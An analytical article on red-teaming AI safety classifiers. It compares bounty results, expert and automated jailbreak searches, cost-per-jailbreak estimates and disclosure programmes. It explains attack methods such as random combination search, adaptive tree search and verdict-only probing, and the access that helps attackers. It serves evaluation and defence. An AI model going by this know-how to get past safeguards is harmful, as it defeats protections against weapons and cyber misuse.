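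In the table, a "serious" jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The first six rows come from Anthropic's own tests, in which a jailbreak counts as universal only if it worked on every question.

| System | Date | Attacker | Access and feedback | Effort or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reported February 2025 | 183 bounty participants | Queries; some grading of answers | Over 3,000 hours | None universal |
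| Public demonstration on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February 2025 | 339 participants | Queries; automatic grader | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | 1 universal |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Reported 2026 | Bounty participants | Queries | 695,000 queries | 13 serious, 4 of them universal |
| Exchange classifier | Reported 2026 | Bounty participants | Queries | 226,000 queries | 2 serious, 1 of them universal |
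| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Reported 2026 | Bounty participants | Queries; sample questions with grading criteria | 569,000 queries | 5 serious, none universal |
| Final system with probe | Reported 2026 | Bounty participants | Queries; sample questions with grading criteria | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | 1 serious, none universal |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Late 2025 | AISI, automated search | Accounts exempt from bans; verdicts only | $330 in queries | Universal |
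| Two models released six months apart | By October 2025 | AISI experts | Expert testing | Expert effort | 40 times more for one than the other |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | AISI experts | Expert testing | Six hours | Universal for cyber misuse |
| GPT-5.6 | By July 2026 | AISI experts | Live classifier labels, monitor's reasoning, policy wording | Often hours per jailbreak | Universal for cyber misuse in every round |
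| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | FAR.AI, random search | Queries; replies don't steer the search | $58 per universal jailbreak | 63 universal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June–July 2026 | FAR.AI, random search | Queries; replies don't steer the search | $278 per universal jailbreak | 18 universal |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | FAR.AI, random search | Queries; replies don't steer the search | Estimated at over $14,000 | None universal |

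### The 2025 bounty and demonstration

In the bounty, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in two months. The public demonstration used eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four methods universal and another borderline, because the borderline method needed parts of an answer fed in and sizeable changes for some questions.

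The two results are consistent. The demonstration took 3,700 of the two tests' combined total of about 6,700 hours. If a universal jailbreak was equally likely to be found in any hour of either test, a single find had a 55% chance of coming from the demonstration.

The participants' combined hours don't reliably show how long one skilled person would need. Participants in the demonstration spent about 11 hours each on average, mostly on attempts that failed. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour worked across all participants. The test therefore measures what people will attempt for modest expected pay, and a well-funded group could hire better searchers for longer.

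### Exchange classifiers and activation probes

Anthropic's older design used one classifier to check the request and another to check only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could make the request and the reply each look harmless, even when the two together were clearly harmful. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then rechecks it together with the reply after each new batch of tokens. This used about 50% more compute than the older pair.

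Attacks on the older design also made the main model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker who needs correct answers would have to keep searching for a method that reduces the model's abilities less. The researchers expected attackers to find such methods, and the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 later left that model's abilities almost intact.

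To reduce the cost, the researchers put a small classifier, about a third as expensive, in front of the main one. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the main one. If the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the main one costs 3, the average cost is $1+0.1\times3=1.3$ units, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Further savings therefore had to come mainly from the small classifier.

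The probe makes the first stage almost free by reusing values that the main model has already computed. At each token $t$, it takes the activations $\psi_t$ from every layer of the model, multiplies them by learned weights $W$ and adds a constant:

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b$$

For a public model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

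Training a probe to work during a reply is awkward because each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple training method would teach the probe to suspect those too. The researchers first average the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a block. They then weight each position's contribution to the training error by

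$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged logit and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weighting favours high values. With $\tau=1$, two positions with averaged logits of −3 and 2 get weights of 0.7% and 99.3%. The harmless opening then hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores also agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier miss different attacks. However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests, and the attackers hadn't been trying to fool it.

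### Thirteen against two

The exchange classifier's rate of serious jailbreaks per query was about half that of the older design. The counts are too small to show that it was harder to beat. Suppose the two systems were equally vulnerable. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 serious jailbreaks had a 24.5% chance of falling on it. The chance that it would get two or fewer is

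$$\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{15}{j}(0.245)^j(0.755)^{15-j}\approx 0.25$$

A result at least this favourable to the new design would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage version and 15% for the final system, each compared with the older design. When the final system is compared with the two-stage version, a split at least as favourable to the final system would occur by chance about half the time. The final system had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the older design's rate of 0.019.

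Pooling the newer designs gives stronger evidence. Together they had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a split that favourable about 4.5% of the time. This assumes the finds were independent, but one person may have reported several related ones.

The tests differed in more than their classifiers. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. From the two-stage test onward, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and showed participants sample questions with grading criteria. Those changes probably made the search easier, so the newer designs may be better than the raw counts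 suggest.

Time to discovery is harder to compare. The one serious jailbreak of the final system took 30 hours to find, which the paper presents as the highest minimum time for any of its systems. But the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the systems are equally hard to beat. The 30 hours also exclude the time spent by participants who failed. Participants spent about 1,736 hours in total, which is closer to the time an attacker of average skill should expect to need.

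### What experts found

The bounty for the two-stage version produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. By itself, this result looked fairly strong, because if the two designs had been equally vulnerable, all four universal jailbreaks in that comparison would have been against the older one only about 9% of the time. But that calculation applies only to searchers like those in the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme, who weren't like those searchers, found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version with substantial effort and automated tools.

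The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. This is the clearest published sign that a developer can make expert search take much more effort in a short time. The ratio alone doesn't show how long the search now takes, since a 40-fold rise could be from ten minutes to just under seven hours or from one day to 40 days. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, and safeguards varied from model to model.

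In AISI's later results, universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse took a few hours of expert work. One for GPT-5.5 took six hours, which would cost $1,200 in labour at an assumed $200 an hour. That estimate excludes the years it takes to become such an expert and any special access.

AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy when it tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that AISI often developed universal cyber jailbreaks within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

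Four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI says it had mitigated all of their findings before launch.

### How FAR.AI priced a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and the researchers tried 1,000 chosen at random. They first tested each combination on eight harmful requests from each domain (such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks). Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. The researchers called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain.

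The headline prices of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the total spending on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The implied totals are about $3,700 and $5,000, respectively. However, an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the 63 found for Grok 4.5 may include many close variants of the same idea.

The researchers therefore also estimated what a budget-conscious attacker would spend to find one:

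$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\bigl[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\bigr]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each candidate on $K_1=8$ requests and runs those that pass on up to $K=103$, enough to be confident that a jailbreak is reliable. $\bar s$ is the share of candidates that pass the screen. $|V|$ is the number of candidates in the pool, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction gives the average number of candidates the attacker works through. $R$ is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and larger if they resemble one another.

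Suppose an attempt costs five cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and none are near-duplicates. Each candidate then takes $8+0.1\times95=17.5$ attempts on average, and the search costs $0.05\times17.5\times50$, or about $44.

By this formula, a universal cyber jailbreak costs $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simpler average and gives $24 for Grok in the same domain. Removing the screen from the search procedure raises the median cost across domains from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini, but does not change the models' ranking.

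The announcement also claims that an attack that cost $58 worked in every domain. In the technical report, a jailbreak counts if it works in at least one domain, and neither random search nor an expert found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is less reliable than the others. When 1,000 candidates all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 333 would have worked. An attacker would then need at least 333 attempts on average, though a lucky one could succeed much sooner. But Timm and colleagues report the same figure, $14,200, wherever they found nothing, including for biology on the two weaker models. By their own formula, the figure should vary with each model's price per attempt and rise about thirteenfold when the attacker skips the screen, yet it stays at $14,200. It is therefore better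 to treat the figure as a sign that the search failed than as an estimate of what a jailbreak would cost on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The automatic grader may also have hidden some jailbreaks. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful answers overall and 33% in biology. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, one that worked on 80% of requests would score about 61%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, even one that worked on every request would score only about 67%. The share must vary, since the test recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But the grader may have made the strongest models look somewhat safer than they are.

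An experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 candidates from the same techniques. On Grok 4.5, 385 of them were universal, so an attacker would need to try about 1.3 candidates on average instead of 16. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 were universal, which cuts the average from 56 to 2.2. Both searches used the same classifiers and models, so the whole difference came from how the candidates were chosen. None of the 500 was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

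Neither search adapted its attacks in response to what the target did. The researchers excluded adaptive methods because they would be too expensive to repeat across so many candidates and requests. They named AISI's verdict-only search as one of the excluded methods. They acknowledged that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working.

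### How a model can pass one test and fail another

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had reported days earlier that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. None of FAR.AI's candidates worked against GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had found a universal jailbreak in six hours. These results are compatible because FAR.AI's candidates were fixed in advance, while AISI's experts could study each failure and try something new. For GPT-5.6, the experts could also see classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning.

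The systems may not have been identical either. OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch, and FAR.AI tested the released version. FAR.AI's result might partly reflect those fixes, but it can't show how long an expert would need to find another jailbreak.

The tests also use different criteria for success. In Anthropic's 2026 study, a method that gets detailed answers to seven of eight questions is a serious vulnerability but not a universal jailbreak. The same 87.5% success rate would pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold. The tests cover different subjects too. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were for cyber misuse, while the questions in Anthropic's bounties were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often ask for the same help, which makes it harder to block attackers without also blocking defenders.

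A failed search shows that one kind of attacker didn't succeed with a given amount of effort and feedback. If another search succeeds, it shows that a jailbreak exists and puts an upper limit on the effort needed by anyone with the same skills and access. The failed search is still better evidence of how many people could find the jailbreak.

### The restriction of Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 because of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had released it on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

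On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

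Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also says the technique reached only into the safety margin. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* is more critical, noting that the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use.

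Both descriptions can be true, because a wide margin makes minor jailbreaks easier to find. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, a tester who gets that request through can count it as a bypass. A developer that widens the margin may therefore see more reported jailbreaks even as the dangerous ones become rarer. Counting bypasses without judging what they unlock would make the more cautious design look worse.

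Anthropic has proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
- how many harmful tasks it works for;
- how much skill and how many retries it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can get hold of it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. The last affects how many people share the cost of a search.

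Most public details of the episode come from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting the order lifted. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Neither Anthropic nor Lutnick disclosed how much effort the Amazon researchers spent finding the bypass, so there is no published search cost for the best-known jailbreak of 2026.

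## How red-teaming must be designed when the classifier is hidden

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an opponent does. When a classifier is hidden, the organiser of the test has to decide how much of it the testers may see. A team that can read the classifier's scores and a team that sees only refusals may test the same system for the same month and report very different results that can both be correct.

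### What each kind of access can show

Testers with ordinary accounts who see only verdicts are in nearly the same position as a real attacker, but they usually stop sooner. AISI sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers in its verdict-only search. A team that stopped after 10,000 could easily miss a jailbreak that a patient attacker would find.

Testers exempt from bans can keep searching, so their success may overstate what an ordinary attacker can do. The developer can partly correct for this by applying its usual ban rule to its record of every flag and counting the accounts the testers would have lost. The count will probably be too high, since someone who risked losing accounts would search more carefully.

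White-box testers can show that a vulnerability exists, but not how much effort an outsider would need to find it. Their findings are most useful to the people who repair the system. For its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, AISI received versions of the models without refusal training, so that testers could attack the classifiers directly, and it could read the safety monitor's written reasoning. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, these tests found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to improve its classifiers and enforcement. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, as necessary for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

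| Question | Suitable access | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hole at all? | Scores, weights and the monitor's reasoning | The time an outsider would need |
| What do the classifiers stop by themselves? | A main model without refusal training | The protection that refusals add |
| What could a group with plenty of accounts do? | Verdicts only, no bans | The price of the accounts |
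| What would an ordinary attacker have to spend? | Verdicts only, with bans in force | Attackers with more time or skill than the testers |
| Would the company notice the search? | Ordinary accounts, with no warning to the monitoring staff | Slower or more widely spread searches |

To estimate how much effort an outsider would need to find the holes that a white-box team found, a developer could give a second team the same system but show it only the classifier's verdicts. The developer would then record how many of those holes the second team finds and how long it takes.

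Published comparisons of attack methods often omit information readers need to judge them. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that using the same test questions and graders doesn't give attackers equal resources, and that many evaluations let each method keep its original search settings. One method may then look better only because it sent more queries.

A red-teaming report should state what feedback the testers received, how many queries they sent, whether the company could ban them, how long they worked, which tools they used and what they knew beforehand. "No universal jailbreak found" is hard to interpret without these details. "Ten testers with ordinary accounts saw only verdicts, sent 40,000 queries in three weeks, lost 60 accounts and found no universal jailbreak" is much more informative. Prior knowledge can matter as much as the number of queries. Timm and colleagues showed that an experienced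 red-teamer's candidate jailbreaks worked far more often than random ones built from the same techniques.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose testers make $n$ independent tries, each with the same chance $p$ of success, and all of them fail. This happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

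After 100,000 failures, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 tries would succeed. Someone who sent 660,000 requests of the same kind could still expect up to 20 successes. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need three million failures.

Grading errors raise the limit. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes, as FAR.AI's did, 100,000 tries count as only 76,400, and the limit rises to about one in 25,000.

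The formula also assumes that each try provides separate evidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a hundred recorded tries in one of their tests amounted to a single attempt, because neither the prompt nor the model's way of choosing words varied.

Even tries that do differ tend to succeed or fail together if they ask for the same forbidden thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked an open model with 100 harmful requests under various defences. By their statistical model, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attempt worked. Statisticians allow for such grouping with an effective number of tries,

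$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of tries per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tries on the same request. Suppose the 100,000 tries consist of 1,000 on each of 100 requests. With a correlation of only 0.01, they are worth about 9,100 independent tries, and the limit on $p$ is eleven times as high. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 200, and the limit is 1.5%.

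Adaptive searchers violate the assumption more, because their chance of success changes as they learn. A thief at the combination lock that clicks at each correct digit needs at most 60 tries, so after 50 failures the thief is certain to open it within ten more. The rule, however, puts the chance of success at no more than 6% per try after those 50 failures, which would give the thief less than a 50% chance of opening the lock in ten more tries.

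For adaptive testers, it makes more sense to count whole searches than individual queries. Suppose 20 teams work separately, each sends 5,000 queries, and none succeeds. That is 100,000 queries but only 20 searches, so the exact formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the chance that a search succeeds. Up to one in seven similar teams might still succeed with the same number of queries. If the teams shared notes, there would be even fewer independent searches.

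None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's two-month bounty in 2024 found a universal jailbreak, so by this rule the limit is 1.6% of such people. In the later public demonstration, one participant in 339 succeeded, which is well within that limit.

### Methods compared by what they need to see

| Method | What it needs to see | Best use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Replies, for grading only | Comparing systems or versions | Attacks that have to adapt |
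| Score-guided search | The classifier's score | The developer's search before release | What the search would cost without the score |
| Verdict-only search | Blocked or passed, over very many queries | Estimating what a patient outsider could do | Jailbreaks very unlike its starting point |
| Attacker model | The text of the replies | Covering thousands of requests cheaply | Ideas beyond the attacker model's ability |
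| Human bounty | Replies, sometimes with a grade | Finding unexpected approaches | Searches that the reward doesn't justify |

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 7,826 harmful requests, which ranged from insults to malware. The study first appeared in June 2026 with results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later version added Fable 5.1. In the adaptive attacks, an open model with its refusals removed used the target's replies to choose its next attempts. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

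| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

A test limited to fixed obfuscation would have made Fable 5 look almost unbreakable. But the rates in the table exaggerate the gap between fixed templates and adaptive search, because Franco tried six templates on each request and counted every try, while each tree search counted once however many queries it sent. The templates produced 17 jailbreaks of Fable 5, so they worked on at most 0.22% of requests. The adaptive search succeeded at least 23 times as often, though it used more queries per attempt. To separate the value of adapting from the value of sending more queries, both methods would need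 the same budget, as *Fair ASR* recommends.

Fable 5 returned empty replies to 44% of attempts in the rewording and tree-search attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the tree search succeeded almost equally often against both models. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack came mostly from declining to answer. Excluding empty replies helps a developer diagnose the main model, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed. Some empty replies may also have come from classifiers, so excluding them could remove part of the defence being tested. The success rate over all attempts is therefore better for estimating the cost of an attack.

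The results also depend on the rule for counting an attack as successful. Across the rewording and tree-search attacks, the success rate against Fable 5 was 4.5% if one judge's vote was enough and 0.8% if all five had to agree. The study had no large human check of the judges' verdicts. It also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so part of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may reflect a better attacker.

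These were single harmful replies, so they don't conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak on Fable 5. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic guards Fable 5 with dedicated classifiers, the tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of requests, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. Just over half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models needed only one round, and Franco infers that further rounds add little. But the search stopped after three rounds, so it didn't test what a patient attacker could do.

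### Stronger attackers and the computing they use

A test with an attacker model also goes out of date as attacker models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. They measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the capability gap between attacker $a$ and target $t$ as

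$$\delta=\ln\frac{s_a}{1-s_a}-\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

where $s$ is the share of questions answered correctly. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the gap is −0.98. If a new attacker scores 90%, the gap becomes +0.81. For most targets, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve in this gap and fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

From this curve, Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers, whom they model as scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, will become less effective as models improve. AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours in 2026, but they had special access, and the forecast is based on attacks of up to 25 tries per request. MMLU-Pro is a rough measure of skill at attack or defence. Scores on it did not predict the robustness of three early Llama models, which the researchers left out of the general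 trend. A small hidden classifier might do badly on MMLU-Pro and still be good at its one task, so the curve can't show how hard the classifier is to beat. The curve does give developers a reason to repeat their tests whenever a stronger open model appears.

Counting tries ignores differences in how much computing each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts computer operations instead, including those needed to run the target, the attacker model and the judge. For each number of tries, it plots the average computing used and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. A model that is always jailbroken on the first try and one that is always jailbroken on the tenth both have a 100% success rate after ten tries, but their curves differ. The paper summarises each curve by the computing needed to reach 50% success.

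A white-box attack needed 20 times as much computing on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and still worked on 94% of requests within ten tries. Part of the increase arises because the measure includes the computing used to run the target, which is greater for a larger model. On a commercial service, the attacker pays for that computing through the price of each query.

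Another comparison shows why red-teamers need more than one attack method. Extra safety training on a different Qwen model reduced an attacker model's success rate from 98% to 75%, but raised the white-box attack's success rate from 36% to 67%.

All of these tests used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, no separate safety classifier and no more than ten tries. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten tries, the researchers record its cost as infinite, although it might have reached 50% with more tries. The curves also omit accounts, flags and expertise, which probably make up most of the cost of attacking a hidden classifier.

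### Testing layers separately and together

An input classifier that reads only the prompt gives the same verdict whichever main model is behind it, so a developer can measure its verdicts once and reuse them. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the verdicts stayed the same for one such classifier across three main models. The developer still has to test how often each model gives a harmful answer to the prompts that pass. Probes read the main model's internal values, so they need new measurements for each model. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked none of 100 attack prompts on one model. When they retrained it for another model and repeated the attack there, it blocked 49.

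Separate measurements can't show how well the layers work together. If two layers miss the same prompt with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both miss it with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measures of overlap that testers often confuse:

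- whether the same harmful requests get past each layer when the attacker writes a new prompt for each one;
- whether the same prompt gets past both layers, which is what the formula describes;
- how often an attacker succeeds against the complete system.

The researchers tested all three on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. The strongest safeguard was a separate classifier. Attacks on each of the other six alone succeeded on 65% to 75% of requests. If the failures had been independent, only 14% of attacks would have got past all six, but the six individual attacks all succeeded on 47% of requests. When the researchers attacked the six safeguards together, 57% of attacks succeeded, so even the 47% figure underestimated how often the combined system could be beaten.

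Two layers can fail on many of the same requests without sharing a flaw, because some requests are easier than others. For this reason, two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that figure. Testers therefore need this baseline before they conclude that two layers are too alike.

Combining the layers also added false positives. All seven together refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, but only 60% had triggered a refusal when the researchers tested the layers one at a time. A layer's strength also depended on the attack. One method succeeded against the separate classifier 3% of the time, while another succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Developers should attack the complete system with several methods and test single layers to learn why an attack worked.

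### Bounties and disclosure

Companies can also let outsiders look for jailbreaks after launch. A bounty programme pays people who find them, while a disclosure programme gives people a way to report them. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, guidance on adapting both kinds of programme to AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the guidance drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest.

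Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The company should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs. If the classifier is hidden, reports should also record the time of each test, because the developer may have changed the classifier since. The two agencies warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity and how public a programme should be.

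In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

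Both bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. Anthropic also grades submissions by a rubric that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this arrangement gives developers a reason to understate severity, because a confirmed universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest in the matter, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper says SpaceXAI sent only an automatic reply to his report of a universal jailbreak.

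Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though unpaid. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The severity scale that Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 suspension could make the grading easier to check. IT Brief New Zealand gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped an attacker greatly, but the same help now adds nothing because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. A severity grade therefore needs to include its date and the tools the jailbreak was compared with.

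The dispute over publication is mostly about how much to reveal and when. Publishing details before the developer has a fix could help attackers, but never publishing them leaves governments, customers and other developers unable to judge the risk. A short delay makes sense for a hosted classifier, because the developer can protect every user with one update. Full prompts can remain dangerous after that update, however, because the same jailbreak may work on another company's system and a variation may get past the fix. Attackers learn much less from the jailbreak's severity, the effort needed to find it and the time the company took to fix it.

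Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division. Agreements would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments and other affected companies at any time. They would eventually like an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and publish how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak. Software security has had such a coordinating body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports about AI systems, though developers don't have to take part.
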